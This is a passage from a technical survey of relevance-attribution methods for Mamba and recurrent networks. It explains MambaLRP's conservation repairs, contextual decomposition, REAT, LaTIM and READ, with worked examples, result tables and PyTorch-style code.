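The last term is the excess. Relative to R(y), it equals x(1 − σ(x)), which is 24% at x = 2 and −176% at x = −2. Below about −1.28, SiLU falls as its input rises, so the relevance changes sign. The excess stays small in absolute terms because σ′(x)x² never exceeds 0.44. At x = 10 it is 0.005, while the output is almost 10.

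Treating σ(x) as a constant in y = x · σ(x) restores conservation. The derivative of y with respect to x is then σ(x), so R(x) = R(y). The published algorithm detaches the ratio SiLU(x)/x. Detaching σ(x) directly gives the same result and avoids dividing by zero when x = 0.

### The selective scan

A token enters the scan both as a signal and through the coefficients Ā, B̄ and C. To separate these routes, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compare the total relevance of x_t and h_{t−1} with that of h_t and y_{t−1}. The two totals should be equal if the first pair receives all its relevance from the second.

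One route gets in the way. C_t depends on x_t but acts on y_t, which is not in the upper group. They solve this by appending a copy of x_t to the state h_t, which doesn't change what the scan computes. C_t then depends on h_t. With θ_t standing for the coefficients Ā_t, B̄_t and C_{t−1}, the chain rule gives

```
R(x_t) + R(h_{t−1}) = R(h_t) + R(y_{t−1})
                      + ∂f/∂θ_t · (∂θ_t/∂x_t) x_t
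                      + ∂f/∂θ_t · (∂θ_t/∂h_{t−1}) h_{t−1}
```

If only the first line were present, relevance would be conserved. This happens when the coefficients are fixed, because h_t and y_{t−1} are then linear in x_t and h_{t−1}. The other two lines are the excess, which arises entirely because the coefficients depend on the input.

Unlike the excess at a SiLU, this one has no general upper limit. If the linear maps that produce B and C have no biases, B and C each add the full relevance of the product again, so the scores sum to three times the output when the step size is fixed. The step size adds another term, which can be positive or negative. For example, a token that increases the step size strengthens its own content in the state but weakens the older content.

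The repair holds all three coefficients constant:

```
h_t = [Ā_t] h_{t−1} + [B̄_t] x_t
y_t = [C_t] h_t
```

For this one input, the scan is now an ordinary linear recurrence, and conservation holds at every step. This applies the signal-take-all rule used for LSTMs to every product in the scan.

Written as explicit rules for one channel, where n runs over the coordinates of its state, the backward pass is

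```
R(x_t)       = Σ_n (B̄_{t,n} x_t / h_{t,n}) · R(h_{t,n})

R(h_{t−1,n}) = (Ā_{t,n} h_{t−1,n} / h_{t,n}) · R(h_{t,n})
             + (C_{t−1,n} h_{t−1,n} / y_{t−1}) · R(y_{t−1})
```

The new content and the old state share the relevance of h_t in proportion to what each contributed to it, as in an LSTM's cell. The last term adds the relevance that the state receives from its own output. Following these rules from y_t back to token j gives

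```
R_{j←t} = C_t (Ā_t ··· Ā_{j+1}) B̄_j x_j / y_t · R(y_t)
```

The numerator is token j's term in the sum that Ali and colleagues wrote out for the scan.

C is easy to overlook because it acts after the recurrence. The equations for MambaLRP hold it constant, and the pseudocode in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' first version, from June 2024, detaches it along with Ā and B̄. If a program detaches only Ā and B̄, and C has no bias, then C_t passes the relevance of y_t back a second time, all of it to position t, where the model reads the state. The scan's total relevance is then twice what it should be.

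### The two-token example again

In the earlier recurrence h_t = (1 − x_t) h_{t−1} + x_t, with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0.8, the output is 1.0. The scan rule holds the factor 1 − x_2 constant at 0.2, so the first token gets a score of 0.2 and the second a score of 0.8, which sum to the output.

Gradient×Input gave 0.2 and 0. The difference is the excess at the second step, where the coefficient 1 − x_2 depends on the token. The coefficient's derivative with respect to x_2 is −1, and it multiplies a state of 1, so the excess is 1 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.8, which exactly cancels the second token's own content.

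The scan rule's result also depends on the order of the two tokens. If 0.8 comes first and 1 second, the second token completely erases the first.

| Method | Scores for 1, then 0.8 | Scores for 0.8, then 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan rule | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 and 1 |
| Gradient×Input, occlusion | 0.2 and 0 | 0 and 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

Only the scan rule shows which tokens' content is in the final state. It doesn't measure the effect of removing a token. In the first order, for example, the second token scores 0.8, although removing it changes nothing.

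### The gate at the end of the block

After the first two repairs, and leaving biases aside, the scan's output y and the gate g each behave like linear functions of the block's input v. Their product p = y ⊙ g is therefore quadratic, and Gradient×Input counts it twice:

```
R(v) = R(p) + R(p)
```

The excess is exactly R(p), whatever the values of y and g. MambaLRP removes it with the half rule, by treating half of the product as a constant:

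```
p = 0.5 (y ⊙ g) + 0.5 [y ⊙ g]
```

This gives R(y) = R(g) = 0.5 R(p). Holding g constant would also conserve relevance, but would give all of it to the scan. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer the half rule because it halves every derivative that passes through the product, which preserves the direction of the gradient.

Adding a gate of 0.5 to the two-token example shows the difference. The scan's output at the second position is 1.0, so multiplying by the gate gives 0.5. We assume the gate depends only on the second token and has no bias.

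| Treatment of the gate | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Half rule | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Gate held constant | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

The half rule keeps the 1 to 9 ratio of the ordinary gradient, while holding the gate constant changes it to 1 to 4. Within a single block, the half rule therefore doesn't change the ranking of tokens. It matters because the residual connection carries relevance past the block without doubling it. In a stack without the half rule, relevance that passes through ten gates is overweighted by a factor of 1,024 relative to relevance that stays on the residual path.

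Another option is to hold the scan's output constant and assign all the relevance to the gate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues rejected this without testing it, because the scan is the part of the block designed to carry information over long distances.

### Normalisation and convolution

MambaLRP also needs a rule for normalisation, which it takes from earlier work on transformers. Mamba usually uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant, so the function is homogeneous of degree zero. By Euler's theorem, the Gradient×Input scores at the layer's input therefore sum to zero, and the total relevance entering the layer is lost.

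For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, and its first coordinate becomes 0.85 after normalisation. If that coordinate is the output, Gradient×Input gives scores of 0.54 and −0.54. The second coordinate's score is negative only because it increases the divisor. Holding the divisor constant changes the scores to 0.85 and 0. As with the gates, this fix gives a score of zero to inputs that affect only the scale.

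Convolutions are linear, so the basic rule (the epsilon rule with ε = 0) already conserves relevance apart from biases. For vision models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead use the gamma rule to reduce gradient noise in deep networks. If a neuron's sum is positive, the rule multiplies each positive contribution by 1 + γ before dividing up the relevance. If the sum is negative, it does the same to the negative contributions.

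With contributions of 2 and −0.5 and an output of 1.5, the basic rule gives 2 and −0.5. A γ of 0.25 raises the first contribution to 2.5, so the shares become (2.5/2) × 1.5 = 1.875 and (−0.5/2) × 1.5 = −0.375. They still sum to 1.5 but cancel less.

The benefit of the γ rule depends on the model. In the language models, a γ of 0.25 brought no visible improvement, so MambaLRP uses the basic rule there. In Vim-S, applying the γ rule to the convolutions raised the faithfulness score, described below, only from 4.684 to 4.715. Applying it to the input and output projections as well lowered the score to 4.196.

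Kakati and Puhan found a far larger effect in VMamba-T, the smaller of two versions of a vision model that scans each image in four directions. On the 1,000 images they used to choose settings, MambaLRP scored 1.891 with γ at zero and 3.848 with γ at 0.25. Scores stayed between 3.79 and 3.85 for γ from 0.15 to 0.35, so the exact value mattered little within that range.

### The modified block

The repairs fit into an ordinary implementation of the block. The following version is in the style of PyTorch:

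```
def rms_norm(v):
    scale = sqrt(mean(v**2) + eps)
    return weight * v / scale.detach()

def mamba_block(v):                        # v is the normalised input
    x = conv1d(linear_x(v))
    x = x * sigmoid(x).detach()            # SiLU, main branch

    g = linear_g(v)
    g = g * sigmoid(g).detach()            # SiLU, gate branch

    B, C  = linear_B(x), linear_C(x)
    delta = softplus(linear_delta(x))
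    A_bar, B_bar = discretise(delta, A, B)

    y = scan(A_bar.detach(), B_bar.detach(), C.detach(), x)
    y = y + D * x                          # skip term

    p = y * g
    p = 0.5 * p + 0.5 * p.detach()         # half rule
    return linear_out(p)
```

The skip term multiplies the scan's input by a learned parameter D and adds the result to the scan's output, as in the version of the scan that Kakati and Puhan give. Since D is the same for every input, the term is linear and needs no change to conserve relevance. An implementer with the original block only has to add the detach operations and the line for the half rule.

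To explain a prediction, the program computes Gradient×Input for the chosen logit on this model. Detaching doesn't affect forward values, so the logit must match the original model's up to rounding. A larger difference means the rewritten block contains an error.

Fast implementations often compute Ā and B̄ inside a single optimised operation, where a program cannot detach them. The program can instead detach Δ, B and C before calling the operation. The result is the same because Ā and B̄ depend on the input only through Δ and B.

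Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the time per explanation for Mamba-130M on short biographies, using one A100 GPU and one text at a time. Integrated Gradients used 30 steps and SmoothGrad 30 samples.

| Method | Seconds without fast kernels | Seconds with fast kernels |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.435 | 0.031 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.756 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 22.8 | 0.974 |
| SmoothGrad | 23.0 | 0.979 |

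With the fast kernels, MambaLRP is about 32 times as fast as Integrated Gradients, roughly as expected given that it needs one backward pass and Integrated Gradients needs 30. It is slightly faster than Gradient×Input, probably because detaching removes parts of the backward computation. The first version of the paper gave 0.3063 seconds where the published version gives 0.0306, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

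On VMamba-T, Kakati and Puhan measured a smaller advantage for MambaLRP over Integrated Gradients, using a different program and GPU. MambaLRP took 0.056 seconds per image, compared with 0.027 for Gradient×Input and 0.191 for Integrated Gradients. It used 0.20 GB of memory, while Integrated Gradients used 1.18 GB. MambaLRP's memory use grows with text length because the backward pass needs the stored activations. Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use by recomputing some activations instead of storing them, but this takes more time.

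### How closely the scores sum to the output

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted the sums of the scores against the outputs of Mamba-130M and Vim-S. The MambaLRP points lay much closer than the Gradient×Input points to the diagonal, where sum and output are equal. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to biases in the linear and convolution layers, which absorb relevance.

The gap can be much larger in other architectures. Kakati and Puhan measured the difference between the sum and the output as a fraction of the output, and reported the median over 1,000 images.

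| Model | Gradient×Input | MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| VMamba-B | 0.86 | 0.19 |

They point out that VMamba has more additive constants than Vim-S, because its normalisation layers add a learned shift and its blocks contain extra feed-forward layers with biases. Some images had far larger errors than the median. By their second measure, the root-mean-square error of MambaLRP's sums was about six times the standard deviation of the outputs. On VMamba, the sum of the scores is therefore a poor guide to the size of the logit, even with the repairs.

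As with an LSTM, recording the biases' shares shows whether they account for the whole gap between the summed token scores and the logit. Each share is the bias times its gradient in the modified backward pass. The token scores, these shares and those of any other additive constants, such as learned position vectors, should sum to the logit up to rounding. If they don't, at least one product, activation or normalisation layer is probably missing its repair. The bias inside the step size contributes nothing because the program detaches the quantity it affects.

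### What each repair contributes

Relevance scores can have the correct sum and still not rank inputs usefully, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also removed the repairs one at a time and tested the resulting scores. Their faithfulness test replaces inputs with zeros in steps of 10%, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and tracks the logit of the predicted class. The faithfulness score, ΔA^F, is the area under the least-relevant-first curve minus the area under the most-relevant-first curve. A random ranking scores about zero, and higher is better.

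The table covers Mamba-130M on SST-2, a two-class dataset of film reviews, and Vim-S on ImageNet. The fourth row replaces the half rule with a gate held constant.

| Version | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate repair | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate held constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without the scan repair | 0.577 | 0.144 |

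The scan repair matters by far the most. Without it, the score falls by 71% on SST-2 and by 97% on ImageNet, leaving the ranking there barely better than random. The SiLU repair changes the score by only about 2%, which fits the small upper limit on its excess. These figures have no error margins, so the benefit of the SiLU repair is uncertain.

The two rows for the gate show that conservation cannot be the whole explanation. Holding the gate constant conserves relevance but scores lower than the ordinary gradient, which double counts. The ordinary gradient overstates the block's total but keeps the gate's part, which evidently contains useful information. The half rule scores highest because it keeps the gate's part and also corrects the total. This is the clearest evidence so far that some of the relevance of a gated signal can belong to the gate.

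The half rule also did better on the ImageNet test in the first version of the paper, by 1.878 to 1.387, although the scores reported there were much lower. Kakati and Puhan's experiments can't add to this comparison, because the VMamba models they used have no gate at the end of the block.

On ImageNet, a baseline with the normalisation repair but none of the three Mamba repairs scored 2.548, far above the 0.144 for the version that lacks only the scan repair. If both treated the scan the same way, repairing the SiLUs and the gate without repairing the scan made the ranking much worse. The drop from 4.715 to 0.144 may therefore partly reflect how the repairs interact, not just the value of the scan repair.

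### Why the half rule works in Mamba but not in an LSTM

When Arras and colleagues applied the half rule to an LSTM trained on film reviews, it ranked words no better than chance. The rule is the best option for Mamba's gate on SST-2, which also consists of film reviews, so the task is unlikely to explain the difference.

The position of the gate is a more likely explanation. In an LSTM, the half rule acts at the forget gate at every time step, so a token ten steps back keeps only 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, of the relevance that signal-take-all would give it along the cell state. The rest goes to whatever controlled the gates in between, including words that had nothing to do with the prediction.

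Mamba applies its gate after the recurrence, so a token's content can travel 1,000 positions within one scan and pass through the gate only once, when it leaves the block. The number of times the half rule halves relevance therefore depends on how many blocks the relevance passes through, not on how far back the token is. Inside the scan, where a half rule would compound as it does in an LSTM, MambaLRP uses signal-take-all. The same rule therefore suits the recurrence in both architectures, which differ only in which rule works best outside it.

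Relevance propagated through an LSTM's sigmoid gates can become very large when a gate's value is near 0.5. Mamba's SiLU gate avoids this problem because its output-to-input ratio is σ(x), which always lies between 0 and 1.

Mamba's gate uses SiLU, which has no upper limit and can be slightly negative, whereas a sigmoid can only scale a signal by a factor between 0 and 1. The gate branch can therefore carry content of its own, and it is less clear which factor is the signal. In later blocks, some of the gate's half of the relevance goes to earlier tokens, because the input to those blocks already mixes them in.

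These explanations follow from the structure of the two networks, and the ablation doesn't distinguish between them. The Moneybag result fits the first, since the half rule worked there in an LSTM without a forget gate. A direct test would apply the half rule to the product Ā_t h_{t−1} in Mamba's scan. If compounding is the problem, early tokens should lose almost all their relevance and the faithfulness score should fall.

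### Tokens that only change what the model remembers

The main objection to MambaLRP is that it assigns no relevance to a token for controlling the memory. A token's step size can reset or preserve the state, as *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) also describes, but MambaLRP treats the step size as a constant.

For example, suppose the first token writes 1.0 to the state of one channel. The second token has a value of zero in this channel, but the other coordinates of its vector raise the channel's step size, which lowers the decay factor to 0.1. An ordinary word in its place would give a decay factor of 0.9. If later tokens leave the state unchanged and the readout coefficient is 1, the output is 0.1. The scan rule gives the first token a score of 0.1 and the second a score of zero. But replacing the second token with an ordinary word would raise the output to 0.9, so the score of zero greatly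 understates the second token's effect.

A word that cancels an earlier statement could act in this way. In a full model, such a word may still get some relevance, because it can write content in other channels or influence the gate at the end of a block. But the method doesn't guarantee this, and that relevance wouldn't measure how much the word erased.

Some evidence suggests that the missing part isn't negligible. Kakati and Puhan, whose method does assign relevance to the selection parameters, found that this relevance was negative in nine of VMamba-T's 14 blocks, while the relevance of the content was positive in all of them.

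The fixed-gate test for LSTMs also works for Mamba, with the coefficients Ā, B̄ and C of every block held fixed instead of the gates. If replacing a token changes the output only when the model recomputes these coefficients, the token's MambaLRP score will not include that effect.

The ablation does not answer the objection. Scores became much worse when the selection parameters received relevance, but that version assigned relevance through the ordinary gradient, which counts the same product more than once. Its failure is evidence against double counting. A rule that divides each product's relevance only once could still give these parameters relevance and rank tokens well.

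## Splitting the hidden state into token contributions in the forward pass

Signal-take-all and MambaLRP's scan rule both fix the gates or coefficients at their observed values before they send relevance backwards. For a single recurrence, fixing them also makes the backward pass unnecessary, because the state is then a sum with one term per token:

```
h_T = Σ_s (a_T ⊙ a_{T−1} ⊙ ··· ⊙ a_{s+1}) ⊙ v_s
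```

Here v_s is what step s adds to the state (i_s ⊙ z_s in an LSTM, B̄_s x_s in Mamba), and each a is the decay factor at a later step (a forget gate or Ā). The forward pass already computes all of these values.

In the two-token example with 1 followed by 0.8, the terms are 0.2 × 1 and 0.8, the same scores as the scan rule gives. The two approaches always agree for a single scan with a linear output. The forward approach keeps each term as a vector, so we can add the terms of a phrase or score a different class without another pass. Activation functions and networks with many layers fall outside this formula and are harder to handle.

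### Contextual decomposition for LSTMs

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition, which splits the gates as well as the state. The user chooses a phrase of one or more consecutive words. At every step, the method writes the cell state and the output each as a sum of two parts, β and γ. β comes from the phrase alone, and γ contains everything that involves other words. The phrase's score is the output weights times the final β.

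To divide a product such as i_t ⊙ z_t, the method first writes each factor as a sum. For the input gate, this is

```
i_t = L(W_i x_t) + L(U_i β_{t−1}) + L(U_i γ_{t−1}) + L(b_i)
```

where L assigns each term inside the sigmoid a share of the gate's value. It then multiplies out the two sums. Products of phrase terms with each other or with a bias go to β. Products that involve any other word go to γ, as does the product of two biases. The output gate stays whole, because splitting it brought no improvement.

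Suppose a phrase has written 1.0 to a cell. At the next step, the forget gate's bias is 2, which would keep the gate 88% open, but a word outside the phrase adds −4 and lowers it to 12%. The new state is 0.12. The method divides the gate into 0.88 from the bias and −0.76 from the outside word. The phrase scores 0.88, the amount that would have remained without that word. The outside word scores zero by itself because it wrote nothing to the cell. A longer phrase that contains both scores 0.12.

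The missing −0.76 is the interaction between the phrase and the outside word, which neither one's individual score includes. Signal-take-all would assign 0.12 to the phrase and 0 to the outside word, so the scores would not show that the word had erased anything. Contextual decomposition can therefore detect an effect that acts through a gate, but only if the user scores the right combination of words. Single-word scores also need not sum to the output.

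Murdoch and colleagues used this to study negation. They scored phrases such as "isn't a bad film", then subtracted the scores of the negation and the negated words. The resulting interaction scores clearly separated negations that make a phrase positive from those that make it negative. With occlusion, the two groups overlapped around zero.

They also looked at film reviews in which a long phrase has the opposite sentiment to the whole review. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well the scores separate positive from negative phrases, compared with 0.61 for Gradient×Input, 0.58 for occlusion and 0.33 for Integrated Gradients. But this test used people's labels for the phrases as the correct answers. Arras and colleagues object that such labels ignore the rest of the sentence, which the LSTM can take into account. If a model treats "favorite" in "used to be my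 favorite" as evidence against the product, a negative score for that word is accurate.

The division of the gates is the method's weak point. For a sum of two terms inside a tanh, the share of the first is

```
L(a) = ½ [tanh(a) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(a + b) − tanh(b)]
```

This is the average of a's effect when it is added before b and its effect when it is added after b. With more terms, the method averages over all orders, except that putting the bias first worked better. If a = 5 and b = −1, the tanh is saturated at 0.999, and removing b would change it by less than 0.001. Yet b gets a share of −0.38, because its effect when a is absent counts for half of the average. The method then multiplies such shares by other shares, and repeats this at every step. Arras and colleagues suspect that this is why the method failed their subtraction test.

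How the method assigns interactions may also have contributed. If a filler token holds the forget gate open, part of the gate's value is attributed to the filler, and the corresponding part of a stored number moves from β to γ even though the number reaches the output unchanged. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, describes the linearisation error as low but identifies the division of credit between a phrase and its interactions as another source of error.

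Scoring every word requires a separate decomposed forward pass for each word, so the number of recurrent steps grows with the square of the text's length. A 1,000-word text takes a million steps, compared with about 2,000 for LRP's single forward and backward pass.

### Additive decomposition for GRUs and LSTMs

REAT, a much faster method, again treats the gates as fixed. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea of crediting each word with the change in the hidden state, h_t − h_{t−1}. These changes add up to the final state, but they don't account for forgetting. In the two-token example, the state is 1 after each step, so the first token would get all the credit and the second none, even though the second token replaced 80% of the state.

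REAT subtracts only the part of the old state that survives, then applies the later decay factors:

```
S(x_t) = w_c · [(h_t − α_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) ⊙ α_{t+1} ⊙ ··· ⊙ α_T]
```

This gives the correct 0.2 and 0.8. For a GRU, α_t is the update gate, and the scores sum exactly to the logit if the output layer has no bias. However, a word's score can include the influence of earlier words, because REAT assigns all the new content at step t to word t, even though that content also depends on h_{t−1} through the recurrent weights. LRP would assign some of it to earlier words.

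For an LSTM, Du and colleagues approximate the cell state by y_t / o_t, which leaves out the tanh. Substituting this into their formula and cancelling the output gates gives

```
S(x_t) = w_c · [o_T ⊙ f_{t+1} ⊙ ··· ⊙ f_T ⊙ (tanh(c_t) − f_t ⊙ tanh(c_{t−1}))]
```

The scores still sum to the logit, but a saturated tanh distorts them. Suppose the last word raises the cell state from 3 to 4, with the forget gate, output gate and output weight all at 1. REAT gives this word 0.004, because the tanh was already near its maximum. Signal-take-all gives it 0.25, a quarter of the output, because the word supplied a quarter of the state.

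Because the gates are fixed, a phrase's score is exactly the sum of its words' scores and needs no extra pass. This also means REAT can't reveal an interaction such as negation, as contextual decomposition can.

Du and colleagues tested the method on 142 film reviews, each made up of two sentences joined by "but". They deleted the sentence with the higher score and measured how much the predicted probability fell.

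| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| State change only | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |

REAT's advantage over the plain state change shows that accounting for forgetting helps. Its lead over Gradient×Input is small except on the LSTM, and the comparison did not include LRP or contextual decomposition. The choice of reviews may also favour methods that emphasise recent words, since the sentence after "but" often decides the sentiment.

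### Token-to-token maps in Mamba language models

Ali and colleagues call the weights in their sum for Mamba's scan hidden attention. These weights leave out the size of the content they multiply, so a token whose content is close to zero can look important if its weight is large. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) combine the weights with the content and follow the result through the rest of the block. This gives a vector T_i(x_j) for each pair of positions, which is the contribution of token j to the block's output at position i. They treat the gate at the end of the block as a fixed multiplier, so the output is attributed entirely to the scan's content. In Mamba-2, a later version with a simpler scan and an additional normalisation layer, they also hold the normalisation's scale constant.

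The SiLU between the convolution and the scan complicates splitting the hidden state by token, because the convolution adds up several neighbouring tokens and the SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. LaTIM applies the SiLU to each token's part separately, as an approximation. With parts of 2 and −1, the true value is SiLU(1) = 0.73, but the separate values are 1.76 and −0.27, which sum to 1.49.

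Pitorro and Treviso removed this error by training a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 further without the SiLU. The error in the last third of the layers fell from 0.57 to zero, and translation quality hardly changed. But the maps matched correct word alignments no better than those of a model that had the same extra training with the SiLU kept. The fix in MambaLRP would also make the sum exact, without retraining. It holds σ(1) = 0.73 constant, so the parts become 1.46 and −0.73, which sum to 0.73.

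Each contribution vector still has to become a single number, and LaTIM offers three ways to do this:

- The ℓ2 variant takes the vector's length.
- The ALTI variant measures how much closer the vector brings a sum of zero to the block's full output. It sets negative results to zero and scales the rest to sum to 1.
- The ALTI-Logit variant projects the vector onto the output weights of the predicted token and combines the results across layers.

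Only ALTI-Logit produces token attributions in the sense used so far, which are signed scores for a chosen output. The ℓ2 and ALTI variants measure how strongly positions influence each other within one layer, whether or not that influence affects the prediction.

The ℓ2 and ALTI variants gave the best maps in the tests. In a copying task, small models repeated a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should depend on its source or a direct neighbour of the source. On Mamba-2, average precision (1 for a perfect ranking) was 0.86 for ℓ2 and 0.49 for hidden attention. On the original Mamba, it was 0.47 for ALTI, 0.36 for hidden attention and 0.22 for MambaLRP. Pitorro and Treviso took the maps from the layer where each model had learned to copy, which suits methods that work one layer at a time.

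For translation, they compared the scores with known alignments between German and English words. The table gives the alignment error rate (lower is better) for two sizes of the original Mamba.

| Method | Layers used | 130M | 370M |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | all | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | all | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| LaTIM, ℓ2 | best one | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | best one | 0.55 | 0.54 |
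| Hidden attention | best one | 0.84 | 0.85 |

MambaLRP also beat ALTI-Logit at both model sizes on two further translation datasets. The ℓ2 variant has the lowest error, but it benefits from using the best layer, which can't be identified without the correct alignments.

LaTIM can still help locate a failure. A 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 always retrieved a number from a text that contained one key, but succeeded only 57.6% of the time with two keys and 33.1% with four. In one failed case, the ℓ2 map highlighted both the correct number and the wrong one the model produced. The hidden attention map also highlighted several irrelevant words.

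### Reading the classifier's state in a video model

A map of all token pairs becomes too large for long sequences. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the hidden attention matrices for a 16-frame video would take 56 GB in each block of VideoMamba-S, a video classifier with 24 Mamba blocks. Their method, READ, computes only the part of these matrices that the classifier uses.

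VideoMamba divides the frames into small patches and puts a class token in front of them. The classifier reads only this token's final vector. Each block scans the sequence in both directions, and in the backward direction the class token comes last, after all 3,136 patches. Its state at that point is the sum from the beginning of this section. In channel c, the contribution of scan position s to the readout is

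```
φ_{c,s} = Σ_n C_n · exp(A_{c,n} · Σ_{r>s} Δ_{r,c}) · Δ_{s,c} · B_{s,n} · u_{s,c}
```

where u is the scan's input, n runs over the coordinates of the state, and C belongs to the class token. The product of all later decay factors has become a single exponential of the summed step sizes, so a running sum gives it for every position. READ then multiplies each contribution by the block's gate at the class token and by the output projection, both fixed at their observed values.

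The next step turns these vectors into evidence for a class. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, the running total at the class token. After the last block, the classifier divides the stream by its root mean square and multiplies the result by the class weights. Projecting the contributions directly onto those weights ignores the division. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), a block adds another (3, 4), and the class depends only on the first coordinate. The block doubles both the vector and its root mean square, so the normalised coordinate stays at 0.85. Holding the final divisor constant at 7.07, as MambaLRP does, would still assign the block 3/7.07 = 0.42.

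READ uses the gradient of the normalised logit, which gives no credit for merely lengthening the stream. A gradient at one point describes only small changes, however, and the median block moves the stream by 23.8% of its length, the first block by 97%. READ therefore averages the gradient along the straight path from the stream before block ℓ, r_{ℓ−1}, to the stream after it:

```
g_ℓ = ∫₀¹ ∇logit(r_{ℓ−1} + s · m_ℓ) ds
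```

Here m_ℓ is the block's output. This is Integrated Gradients applied only to the final normalisation and classifier, with the stream before the block as the baseline. The integral involves vectors the size of a single token, so evaluating it at 16 points takes little computation and no further runs of the network. The projections of the m_ℓ onto these directions sum to the full change in the logit from the class token's initial embedding to the final stream.

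The scores belong to positions in the scan's input, where the convolution has already mixed neighbouring patches. READ distributes each score among those patches in proportion to the absolute weights of the convolution, separately for each channel. On average over the blocks of VideoMamba-S, the current patch receives 32%, the one before it 34%, and the two before that 24% and 11%. Without this step, the map would be shifted by about one patch. The proportions don't depend on what the patches contain, so an empty patch next to an informative one also receives part of the score.

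Two post-processing steps make the map sparser. READ keeps only the 96 channels in each block with the largest weights for the class. It also reduces a patch's score if its contributions cancel, multiplying the score by the square of

```
coherence = |sum of contributions| / sum of |contributions|
```

A patch with contributions of 0.6 and 0.4 keeps its score of 1. Another patch's contributions of 3 and −2 also sum to 1, but their coherence is 0.2, so its score falls to 0.04. By READ's estimate, both patches had the same net effect on the logit, so the final scores indicate where the evidence is consistent and no longer add up to the output.

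Even before post-processing, READ is exact only within a block, where the sum over positions correctly divides what the class token receives from one scan. Across blocks, it uses a first-order approximation that treats each block's output as passing unchanged to the final normalisation, although later blocks also process that output. A position in a later block also contains information that earlier blocks mixed in from other patches, but READ attributes that information to the patch at that position. MambaLRP avoids this by propagating relevance through every block to the input.

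### What the forward pass saves

Trędowicz and colleagues measured how much time and memory an explanation takes for VideoMamba-M, a larger model with 32 blocks, on one RTX 4090 GPU. The figures exclude the ordinary forward pass, which takes 37 ms and 0.51 GB.

| Method | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| READ | 125 ms | 3.47 GB |
| READ, streamed | 172 ms | 0.06 GB |
| MambaLRP, re-implemented | 143 ms | 7.01 GB |
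| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 2,017 ms | 5.47 GB |

The main text of the paper gives 88 ms for READ on this model, which does not match the paper's table. The appendix lists 88 ms as the total time for the smaller VideoMamba-S, so the figure in the main text is probably for the wrong model.

READ has little or no speed advantage over an efficient implementation of MambaLRP. The released MambaLRP code took almost 20 seconds only because it loops over positions in Python. READ does use less memory, because a backward pass needs stored activations from all the blocks, whereas READ can add up one block's scores and discard its data before the next block runs. This streamed version produces an identical map with less than 1% of the extra memory that MambaLRP needs.

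### When to use a forward decomposition

READ is worth considering when a sequence is too long for a backward pass to fit in memory. LaTIM suits questions about a particular layer, such as which source word a translation model reads at a given step, and contextual decomposition suits questions about how words interact in short texts. For tracing a deep language model's prediction back to its tokens, the evidence so far favors MambaLRP, which outperformed ALTI-Logit. READ might also work on language models, since a Mamba language model predicts from the state at its last position, but Trędowicz and colleagues tested it only on VideoMamba classifiers with a class token. On those models, its scores were roughly as faithful as MambaLRP's overall.

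Apart from contextual decomposition, these methods give a token no credit for changing a gate. An experiment by Trędowicz and colleagues suggests that this omission matters. They ran VideoMamba on one video while replacing some of its internal values with those from another, for 40 pairs of videos in each of two datasets. When they replaced only the gate at the end of each block, the model predicted the other video's class in 88% of pairs in one dataset and 92% in the other. When they replaced the selection parameters Δ, B and C instead, it did so in at most 2%.

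They take this as support for READ, because READ uses the gate's value as a multiplier. But the gate's value also depends on the video, and READ gives no relevance to the patches that determined it. If the gate largely decides the class, those patches may be an important part of the explanation. The result also fits MambaLRP's ablation, where giving the gate half the relevance worked better than giving it none.

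The selection parameters also mattered. Fixing them lowered the correlation between the model's logits and those for the original video from 1 to about 0.3, so the prediction no longer followed either video. The parameters evidently have to match the content they act on.

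## Giving credit to the selection parameters by comparing with a reference input

To give a gate credit, we need to know what its value would otherwise have been. Reference-based methods get this value by running the network on a second, neutral input, called the reference. They then explain the difference between the two outputs. A forget gate of 0.9 gets relevance only if its value on the reference is different.

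### DeepLIFT at a gate

The starting point is DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). It distributes Δf = f(x) − f(x⁰) among the inputs, where x⁰ is the reference and Δ marks a change from it. The backward pass carries multipliers instead of relevances. A neuron's multiplier is its contribution divided by its change, so it works like a derivative for a finite step. In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. For a function of one input, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx. As with derivatives, multipliers are multiplied along each path and summed over paths. An input's score is its multiplier times its change.

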